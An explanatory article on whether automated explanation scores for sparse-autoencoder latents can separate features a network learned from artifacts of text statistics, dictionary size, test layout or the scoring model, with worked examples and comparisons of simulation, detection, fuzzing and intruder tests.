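# Can automated explanation scores tell real model features from artifacts of the data?

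## What is being explained, and what would count as an artifact

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the inner workings of neural networks. One model reads texts that strongly activate a small unit of a network and writes a short explanation of what the texts have in common, such as "text in Arabic script". A second model uses the explanation to predict where in other texts the unit will be active. The accuracy of those predictions is the explanation's score. Researchers use these scores to pick out units worth studying and to compare different ways of dividing a network into units. However, a high score can have several causes, and only some of them are in the network.

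### Activations and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from what it reads and adds the result back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. So the vector halfway through a network may still carry a clear trace of the token it started from.

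An activation is the number that a unit inside the network, such as a neuron, outputs at one token of a text. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can run a large body of text through the network and look for a pattern in the places where the neuron's activation is highest. Often they find several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and no short explanation will fit one well.

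One popular explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that each feature, meaning a property that the network itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions. However, the features then interfere with one another, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, this interference seldom causes problems.

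*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The paper leaves open how much of this carries over to real language models.

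### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition holds, neurons are the wrong units, and one would like to recover the longer list of feature directions behind them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. It rewrites the activation vector *x* of a layer as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned set. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and leaving out a constant offset,

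$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b).$$

Each *j* indexes one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer. The number $z_j$ is the latent's activation, and the vector $d_j$ is its decoder direction. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. The function *f* sets most of the $z_j$ to zero; a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero.

The encoder ($W_{enc}$ and $b$) determines when a latent fires by comparing *x* with a stored pattern and letting the latent through if the match is good enough. The decoder determines what the latent writes back, which is $z_j$ times $d_j$. Training normally adjusts both together, but nothing in the formula forces them to agree. The explainer and the scorer use only $z_j$, the record of when the latent fires. Two latents that fire on exactly the same tokens will therefore earn the same score for the same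 explanation, even if one adds a meaningful direction back into the stream and the other adds a random one.

SAE training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\right].$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the latents' total activity, which pushes most of them towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead cap the number of latents that may be active. Neither term measures meaning or what the network does with *x*. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE could therefore, in theory, pick up structure in the training data that has no relevance to the network's function.

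Dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents for each dimension of the residual stream. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 2,304 dimensions, this gave 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting. For Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta, it gave 131,072.

### Explaining latents in bulk

At five minutes each, labeling the 73,728 latents of that single layer by hand would take one person about 6,100 hours, or three working years, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a way to automate the same task for neurons, using GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. The explainer reads excerpts on which the unit is active, together with the activations, and writes an explanation of about a sentence. The scorer reads only that explanation and a set of excerpts, and predicts the unit's activity.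 The explanation score comes from comparing these predictions with the true activations, in one of several ways described in the next section. OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. Researchers then applied the method to SAE latents, and it has become the usual way to score their interpretability.

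One latent shows how the loop can go wrong. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before any training. The largest model they used, Pythia-6.9B, has 6.9 billion weights. In the untrained version these are random numbers, and the model cannot predict text. Yet one latent in an SAE on layer 12 of the untrained model has the same active token, "trainers", in its three strongest examples. One comes from a page about tennis clubs, where trainers are people. Another, from a market report, lists "task trainers" next to patient simulators, and the third advertises Asics shoes. The activations are 13.125, 13.0625 and 13.0, so the change of meaning makes almost no difference to the activation.

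The explainer fluently describes this latent as covering nouns for people who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations for standards or technologies. Only the part about people fits any of the three texts, and it fits just one (the other parts may come from weaker examples further down the list). But a scorer given the phrase "people who train others" has a fair chance of guessing right when a text contains the word "trainers". So even a network that has learned nothing can have a very regular latent with a sensible-looking explanation.

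### Three meanings of "real feature"

Whether the "trainers" latent is a real feature depends on what "real" means, and the literature has no agreed definition. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues consider calling any function of the input a feature, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also consider restricting the word to properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything a network discovers before we do. They settle on properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. For judging explanation scores, it is more useful to separate three claims someone might make about a latent.

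One claim is that the network *learned* the feature in training. For "trainers" this is false by construction, because only the SAE was trained, not the network.

Another is that the dictionary *found* the feature, meaning that the SAE's training moved the latent towards a pattern that exists in the activations. A latent that lines up with a concept only because the dictionary has so many directions does not qualify. The "trainers" latent probably meets this standard, because even a random embedding table gives a token the same vector every time it occurs, so there was a stable pattern to find. The latent may well describe the activations accurately without being evidence that the model learned anything.

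The last claim is that later layers *use* the feature. A strict version, in the discussion of the online essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, requires a feature to be a direction with a specific function in the model. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that decompose activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which account for the statistics of those vectors. These need not be "features of the model", which the model's computations rely on. The layers above the "trainers" latent receive its direction, mixed in with everything else, but their weights are random too, so it would be odd to say that they use it for anything.

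Even in a trained network, a perfect explanation score would not show whether this last claim is true. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would be correct and get the same score in both cases.

### Four sources of artifact

An artifact here is a high explanation score that would have occurred even without the thing it is supposed to be evidence for. Artifacts can come from four sources, and each requires a different control, meaning a rerun of the pipeline with one part replaced by something uninformative.

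One source of artifacts is the regularities of the text, as in the "trainers" example. Language has many rare words and many words that occur mostly with a particular topic. A unit that only tracks one rare word will have very uniform examples and an easy explanation, whatever network it is in. A random-network control tests for this by running the same pipeline on a network with random weights. Any score that remains cannot be due to what the network learned. Heap and colleagues also ran a version in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding, so that "trainers" no longer has a stable vector. Comparing the two controls shows how much of the score depends on the token's identity.

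A large dictionary can also produce artifacts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. If one random direction in ten thousand tracked a given concept well, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would contain about seven such directions. These chance matches distort results most when someone searches the dictionary and reports the best match, and have less effect on an average over randomly chosen latents. A frozen-dictionary control helps test whether the dictionary found its features. It uses a trained network but holds some of the SAE's weights at or near random values. The test is imperfect because the rest of the SAE still trains and can compensate for some of the randomness.

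The layout of the test can also raise scores. In one common scoring task, fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, noticed that a widely used collection of these tests centers most of its positive excerpts on the token with the strongest activation. A scorer that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked will therefore do well without reading the explanation or the excerpt. Chen calls this an explanation-free rule, and the control is to check whether the scorer beats the best such rule on the same items.

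Finally, the scorer is itself a language model, and it may score vague explanations too highly or respond more to an explanation's wording than to its meaning. One way to check is to give it a shuffled explanation, written for some other latent. If the score hardly drops, it depended little on what the original explanation said. Chen asks that the scorer beat every explanation-free rule in a list fixed beforehand, and that a shuffled explanation lower its score to the level of those rules or below. A milder check changes the explanation's words but keeps its meaning. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this with paraphrases, and also varied the explainer, the body of text and the random draw of examples. These tests measure reliability, which is whether the same latent gets the same score twice. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be an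 artifact, as the score for "trainers" presumably would be on every rerun.

If latents from a random network score as well as latents from a trained one in these controls, the score cannot distinguish the two sets. This does not show that the trained network's latents are artifacts, because the two sets may score well for different reasons. Heap and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

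None of the four controls tests the claim about use. Testing it requires changing the latent's activation and observing the effect on the network's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) includes this test in its method by interpreting each explanation in two ways. As an observation, "this neuron is about X" means that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to X and on no others. As a claim about intervention, it means that the neuron causally carries the concept X, so intervening on the neuron should alter how the model handles X. Explanation scores test only a loose form of the observational reading.

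## How an explanation is turned into a score

Most of today's explanation scores are based on the method OpenAI published in 2023. Researchers have since replaced it with tests that need less compute, but these keep its basic design and some of its weaknesses.

### Simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, recorded each neuron's activation at every token, and kept the 20 texts on which the neuron was most active. The team then gave GPT-4 examples from this set, listing each token with its activation, and GPT-4 described in a short phrase what the neuron responds to. Strongly activating texts led to better explanations than random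 ones did.

In the scoring step, GPT-4 acts as a simulator. It receives the explanation and a text without activations, and it predicts a value for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the truth:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's true activation at token *i*, $s_i$ is the simulated activation, and the bars mark averages over all tokens in the test. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the simulator only has to match the pattern of the activations, not their size.

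The score depends heavily on which texts are in the test. Neurons tend to fire rarely, so a handful of random texts may contain no activity at all, leaving nothing to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixed strongly activating texts with random ones. This solves the problem but makes the test easier. Suppose the test contains equal amounts of top and random text, and a neuron fires on a random half of the tokens in the top texts and never in the random texts. An explanation that only names the topic of the top texts might lead the simulator to predict 1 throughout them and 0 everywhere else. The correlation would be 0.58, even though the explanation does not help predict which tokens within a text activate the neuron.

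The scores were low. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 on the top-and-random measure, and about 0.3% of all neurons, roughly a thousand, reached 0.8. Scores fell in deeper layers and fell steeply for larger models. They rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that human explanations were still better than GPT-4's.

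The team compared its explanations with a lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that average whenever the token appears. The team also had GPT-4 write explanations from only the table's top entries. The table is a useful baseline because it ignores context. If it predicts a neuron's activations about as well as a written explanation does, the explanation has probably captured little more than a list of words.

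Bills and colleagues took a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After several rounds, the directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. This fits the idea that neurons are the wrong units and that better ones exist in the same layer. However, because the search optimized the score itself, the result shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to explain, but not that the network learned or uses them.

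OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. A short phrase can't adequately describe a polysemantic neuron, or one that tracks a concept people have no word for. The explanations describe correlations in a particular body of text, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on other kinds of text. The procedure also used a lot of computing power. The team worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that helped the simulator in ways people couldn't follow, so they checked whether people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations, and found that they did. But high-scoring explanations could still be quite inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an audit in which explanations for even the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons had a precision of only 0.64, meaning that about a third of the activity they predicted did not occur.

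Some of the low scores come from limiting each explanation to one phrase. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split a neuron's activations into several groups by meaning, explained each group separately, and revised the explanations using the neuron's real activations. This produced significantly higher correlations than a single pass did for the same neurons, so a low score can result from a poor explanation.

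### The word "stop"

An explanation can also score high because it is too broad. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a similar case in 2024 to argue that simulation gives high scores to broad explanations.

Take a test of 100 tokens in which "stop" occurs 10 times. The latent has activation 1 on the five occurrences that follow "don't", and 0 on everything else. Now suppose the explanation is simply "the word stop". The simulator predicts 1 on all ten occurrences. The averages of the activations and the predictions are 0.05 and 0.10, and both are 1 on 5% of tokens, so

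$$r = \frac{0.05 - 0.05\times 0.10}{\sqrt{0.05\times 0.95}\,\sqrt{0.10\times 0.90}} \approx 0.69.$$

Half of the predicted firings never happened, and the explanation left out the only thing that distinguishes this latent from a detector of the word "stop". Even so, its score of 0.69 would have been far above the average for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the explanation predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. A broad explanation has high recall and low precision, and a narrow one has the reverse. The explanation in the last row of the table is too narrow and covers only three of the five firings.

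| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "stop" after "don't" at the start of a sentence | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

If other words replace the five occurrences of "stop" that don't activate the latent, the explanation "the word stop" predicts every activation correctly and scores 1.0. The latent and the explanation are unchanged, but the test no longer includes the only items that could show that the explanation is wrong.

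Near-miss negatives are texts that fit a plausible wrong explanation but do not activate the latent. Without them, a test can measure recall well but barely measure precision. Top-and-random sampling supplies very few of them, because its top texts all activate the latent and its random texts are mostly about unrelated topics.

### Detection and fuzzing

Scores from EleutherAI have largely replaced simulation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts that activate a latent from texts that do not. Their scorer no longer has to predict how strongly the latent activates. They argue that this loses little, because an SAE latent is inactive almost all the time, so most of the variation in its activity lies in whether it fires at all.

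In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five short texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each text, depending on whether it expects the latent to fire anywhere in it. In fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens, some of the marks are wrong on purpose. In EleutherAI's first version, for every five texts with the active tokens marked there were two in which the marks stood on randomly chosen inactive tokens. (The layout of such marks can itself give the answer away, as Chen noticed.)

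With 50 correctly marked texts and 20 wrongly marked ones, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

TP and FN count the positive items the scorer gets right and wrong, and TN and FP do the same for the negative items. A scorer that always answers "yes" now gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

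A scorer can also give a degree of confidence, *q*, in place of a plain yes or no. The usual measure is then the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q^+ > q^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q^+ = q^-).$$

Guessing again gives 0.5, and 1 means that every positive item ranks above every negative one.

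Cost was a major reason for the switch. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per latent, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents costs $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. The cheaper form of simulation, which makes all its predictions in one pass, costs about $3,600. It also needs access to the simulator's internal probabilities, which leading commercial providers do not release. Simulating one token at a time avoids this requirement but costs about $18,700. For a dictionary with millions of latents, the choice of scoring method determines whether anyone can afford to test more than a small sample.

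Across 800 explanations of latents in Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with simulation scores (rank correlation 0.75), and detection scores less so (0.44). Fuzzing also came closest to human judgment. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted the texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two scores that need even less compute did much worse. One measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.34. The other measures how similar the explanation and the text are when a small embedding model turns them into vectors, and its correlation was 0.32.

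Scoring methods can disagree sharply about the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", plus some words about tone. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The latent mostly fires on "is", and a scorer that sees "is" marked can tell that it fits the explanation. But so many English sentences contain a linking verb that the explanation doesn't help the scorer pick out the texts that activate the latent. Another latent's explanation, web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, whereas the simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the latent.

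Neither test solves the "stop" problem. Paulo and colleagues score each latent on 100 activating texts and 100 randomly drawn non-activating ones. Suppose "stop" without "don't" appears once in 10,000 tokens. A hundred random 32-token texts contain 3,200 tokens, so there is about a 73% chance that none of them includes such a "stop". In that case, the explanation "the word stop" would get a perfect detection score. If all 100 non-activating texts contained "stop" without "don't", the same explanation would score 0.5.

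Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. They suggest taking negatives from texts that activate a similar latent, one whose decoder direction is nearly the same. EleutherAI had tried this in 2024, but similar latents often fire on the same text, which then can't serve as a negative, and the team had not fully solved that problem. They also found that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. They also asked a language model to write ten texts that should activate a latent, given its explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the texts did not activate the latent. Either the model wrote poor examples or the explanations left out some of the context the latent needs.

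### Which measures notice a bad explanation

The score depends on the formula as well as the texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collected 18 measures from 19 studies of vision and language models and put each through two simple tests. Both tests start from the correct labels for a unit, which record whether the concept is present in each input.

For the missing labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. For the extra labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound measure should give the damaged labels a lower score than the correct ones. The result of each test is the share of units for which the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a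 measure must reach a share of over 90% in both tests, on real units and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table gives some of the results for real units.

| Measure | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% |
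| Correlation, uniformly sampled texts | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: the last three in the table, cosine similarity, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs where concept and activity both occur by the number where at least one does. Pearson correlation, the formula Bills and colleagues chose, passes when the test texts are a fair sample but fails when half of them come from the top of the unit's range, as theirs did.

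The main cause of failure is that units are rarely active. For units active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test. In the "stop" example, the explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall and a precision of one half, like the explanations that test creates. Its balanced accuracy in the 100-token test is 0.97, much higher than its correlation of 0.69. If the same ten occurrences are spread over 10,000 tokens, the five false alarms become a tiny fraction of the 9,995 tokens on which the latent is inactive. Balanced accuracy rises to 0.9998, so the extra labels lower it by less than the 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues require. The correlation barely changes, at 0.71.

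When real explanations are too broad, they err towards related things, such as "animals" for a unit that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories in place of random labels and got essentially the same results. They also checked whether the measures scored correct explanations higher than incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation on a fair sample reached 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUROC 0.77, and top-and-random correlation 0.66. The top-and-random score may be lower partly because of noise, since that version used only 50 inputs per neuron.

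These results do not fully discredit detection and fuzzing. Both use test sets with a large share of positives, so easy negatives cannot dilute the false alarms as they do when balanced accuracy is computed on natural text. But the test sets mostly leave out the examples that would cause false alarms. Switching from balanced accuracy to correlation would not help, since perfect predictions on easy items get a perfect score under any formula.

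Sampling fairly would help, but for a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, the scorer would have to judge a million tokens of text to cover about 100 firings. Near-miss negatives can reveal the same errors with less text, if someone can guess in advance what the errors will be.

### Scoring without an explanation

A low score can come from an uninterpretable latent, a poor explainer or a poor scorer. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the explainer as a possible cause. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from non-activating ones after seeing some examples, even if no one can put the difference into words.

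Their main test is intruder detection. The evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that does not. The active tokens are marked in the four texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and were right 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on only one in seven.

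Language models' scores agreed well with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Where the two differed, the humans mostly found the latents more interpretable. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the language models are not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see.

Human intruder scores correlated more strongly with scores from the older fuzzing test (0.77) than with those from the older detection test (0.48). Fuzzing therefore seems to measure much the same regularity as the intruder test, which uses no explanation. Detection seems to depend more on something else, perhaps on how well the explanation describes whole texts.

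Paulo and Belrose also offer a faster test that needs no large language model. A small embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the test measures whether a new activating text lies closer to the other activating texts than to the non-activating ones. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the human intruder scores after they trained the embedding model further on this kind of task, but at only 0.42 without that training. They trained it on latents that already had high fuzzing and detection scores, which may partly explain why the new test agrees so closely with fuzzing (0.87).

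A variant of the intruder test checks whether the strength of an activation carries information that a yes-or-no test would miss. All five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If a latent only signalled that one concept was present, its strong and weak activations should look alike, and the evaluator would have to guess. But when four texts came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents cannot be both monosemantic (responding to a single concept) and binary.

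The "trainers" latent from the untrained Pythia model would presumably do very well in the intruder test. Four texts would have "trainers" marked and the fifth would have random words marked, so the intruder would be easy to spot. Leaving out the explanation removes one source of error, but a latent that behaves regularly still gets a high score, regardless of where the regularity comes from.

### Latents with several meanings

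Researchers often take a high score as a sign that a latent is monosemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the usual scores can miss polysemantic latents. They imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A uniformly drawn test sample will probably contain neither. In that case, the explanation "mentions of Socrates" correctly predicts that the latent won't fire anywhere in the sample, so it looks perfectly accurate.

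This is a fair criticism of uniform sampling, but it does not apply to the detection test as Paulo and colleagues run it, with 100 activating texts for every latent. If the two triggers are equally common, an explanation that names only one will miss about half of these texts, and its balanced accuracy will be around 0.75. It is harder to fix the problem that the explainer might write "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", which is correct and would earn full marks even though the latent has two unrelated meanings. An explanation score measures whether a description fits, and a list can fit as well as a concept. The intruder test seems better suited to catching this, because a mixture of philosophers and city guides makes it less obvious which text does not belong.

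Zhang and Wang want the latents of an SAE to be *atomic interpretable units*, matching concepts one to one. Whether an SAE comes close depends partly on how one averages across its latents. Most evaluations weight every latent equally, though some latents are far more active than others. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of all activation. They define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input, and score latents separately at each level of dominance.

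Zhang and Wang's test also takes into account how strongly a latent activates. The language model sees three texts, taken from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and must rank them using only the explanation. The score is the share of questions with a perfect ranking, which would be one in six by guessing. To compare this test with older ones, Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and, for each one, a false explanation with the high and middle activations swapped. The true explanation scored higher on the ranking test in all 80 cases. It scored higher in 67 cases on a test that predicts activation on a fixed scale, as Bills and colleagues did, and in at most 22 on the yes-or-no tests. The yes-or-no tests were unlikely to do well because the swap does not change when a feature fires.

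Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% on the ranking test, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, though two of the seven SAE designs do not show it. In BatchTopK, the design with the largest gap, scores rise from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. So the latents that account for most of the activity score, if anything, slightly lower than a plain average suggests.

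A second finding, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*, would not show up in any explanation score. They describe two latents in an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small relative of the model in the "trainers" example. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their test texts the latents fired 316 and 57 times, and only seven of those firings coincided, so each could easily get its own explanation and a good score. But their decoder directions are similar (their cosine similarity is 0.74, where 1 would mean identical), and adding either one to the model's activations has much the same effect on its output. So although the latents look like two features from when they fire, their effect on the model is closer to that of one feature split in two.

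### Activations are all that counts

The sharding case follows from a general property of these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly every measure in the literature can take the form

$$\text{score} = M(a, c),$$

where *a* is the list of the unit's activations on the test texts, *c* is the list of predictions or labels that come from the explanation, and *M* is a formula such as correlation or balanced accuracy. The scorer produces *c* from the explanation and the texts alone. The unit itself enters only through *a*.

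The explainer also works only from a set of texts and the unit's activations on them. Once the texts, the prompts and the two language models are fixed, the explanation and its score depend only on the activations, apart from chance variation in what the models write. So two units with the same activations get the same score, even if one belongs to a trained network and the other to an untrained network or a short program that outputs 1 whenever "stop" follows "don't". The same is true of intruder detection and the ranking test, which use no information about a latent except its activations. Tests that intervene on the model are exceptions.

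Better language models will not remove this limit. Even a perfect explainer and a perfect scorer would give the three-line program a perfect score, because the explanation would be true. A score measures how well a description fits a pattern of activity, not where the pattern came from. Scores can help determine the origin only if they are compared with scores from a control.

How much a given score is worth as evidence then depends on a ratio:

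$$\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{latent from the trained system})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{latent from the control})}.$$

Suppose 60% of latents in a trained system score above 0.8. If 5% of the control's latents do, the ratio is 12, and a score above 0.8 is good evidence that the latent depends partly on training. If 55% of the control's latents do, the ratio is 1.09, and the score is almost no evidence about the latent's origin. The trained system's percentage is the same in both cases, so a report also needs to give the control's percentage to show whether a high score is evidence of training.

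Paulo and colleagues included controls. With randomly chosen explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.51, about what guessing gives. For an SAE with random, untrained weights, attached to an ordinary trained model, the median was 0.55, and three quarters of the latents scored below 0.60. For the trained SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median was 0.76, and three quarters scored above 0.67. A fuzzing score of 0.76 is good evidence that a latent did not come from a completely random SAE. But Gemma was fully trained in both cases, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.76 shows only that training the SAE made a difference. Testing what Gemma learned would require a control with a random network in place of Gemma.

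## Whether the scorer reads the explanation or the layout of the test

A scorer's correct answers can be credited to the explanation only if the test items don't reveal those answers in some other way. Chen measured how much the items reveal by using rules that answer without the explanation, based only on each token's position, whether it is marked, and which excerpt it belongs to.

Most of the data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of SAE latents along with test results. Chen picked 500 latents at random from an SAE on GPT-2 small and collected 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for them. The scorer was Gemini 2.0 Flash in 500 runs, Llama 3.1 70B in 500 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. Neuronpedia keeps the scorer's answers but doesn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code. This required inferring which version of the code, and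 so which random seed, Neuronpedia had used. The last column of the table shows which results depend on this reconstruction.

| Test | Explanation-free rule | Rule | Language model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fuzzing | "Yes" if the center token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 | Rebuilt marks, inferred seed |
| GPT-2 fuzzing | "Yes" if the number of marks differs from the negatives' number | 0.969 | 0.838 | Rebuilt marks, seed irrelevant |
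| Gemma fuzzing | Center rule, as above | 0.552 | 0.794 | Rebuilt marks, inferred seed |
| Gemma fuzzing | Count rule, as above | 0.981 | 0.794 | Rebuilt marks, seed irrelevant |
| OpenAI simulation | Predict 1 on the first five texts, 0 on the rest | 0.227 | 0.160 | Rule chosen after seeing the data |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations.

### Peaks in the middle of the window

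A stored test has twenty activating excerpts and five non-activating ones, nearly all of them 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia cuts each activating excerpt around the token with the strongest activation, so this token came ninth in 91.3% of the activating excerpts.

To see how much this is worth in a simulation test, take a rule that predicts 1 at the center of every excerpt and 0 everywhere else. If the latent is never active away from the center, the rule's correlation with the true activations is

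$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where π is the share of tokens that are at a center, and κ is the standard deviation of the center activations divided by their mean. Suppose a latent has activation 1 at the center of all twenty activating excerpts and 0 on every other token, including all those in the five non-activating excerpts. The 25 center activations then have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so κ is 0.5. With π = 1/17,

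$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.941}{0.941 + 0.25}} \approx 0.89.$$

The rule loses points only on the five non-activating excerpts, and it works equally well for a latent about tennis and one about tax law.

Real latents are also active away from the center. For the first 50 latents in Neuronpedia's list, the center token accounted for an average of 68% of the total activation. Across the 500 random latents, the rule's average correlation was 0.732, which is still very high for a simulation score.

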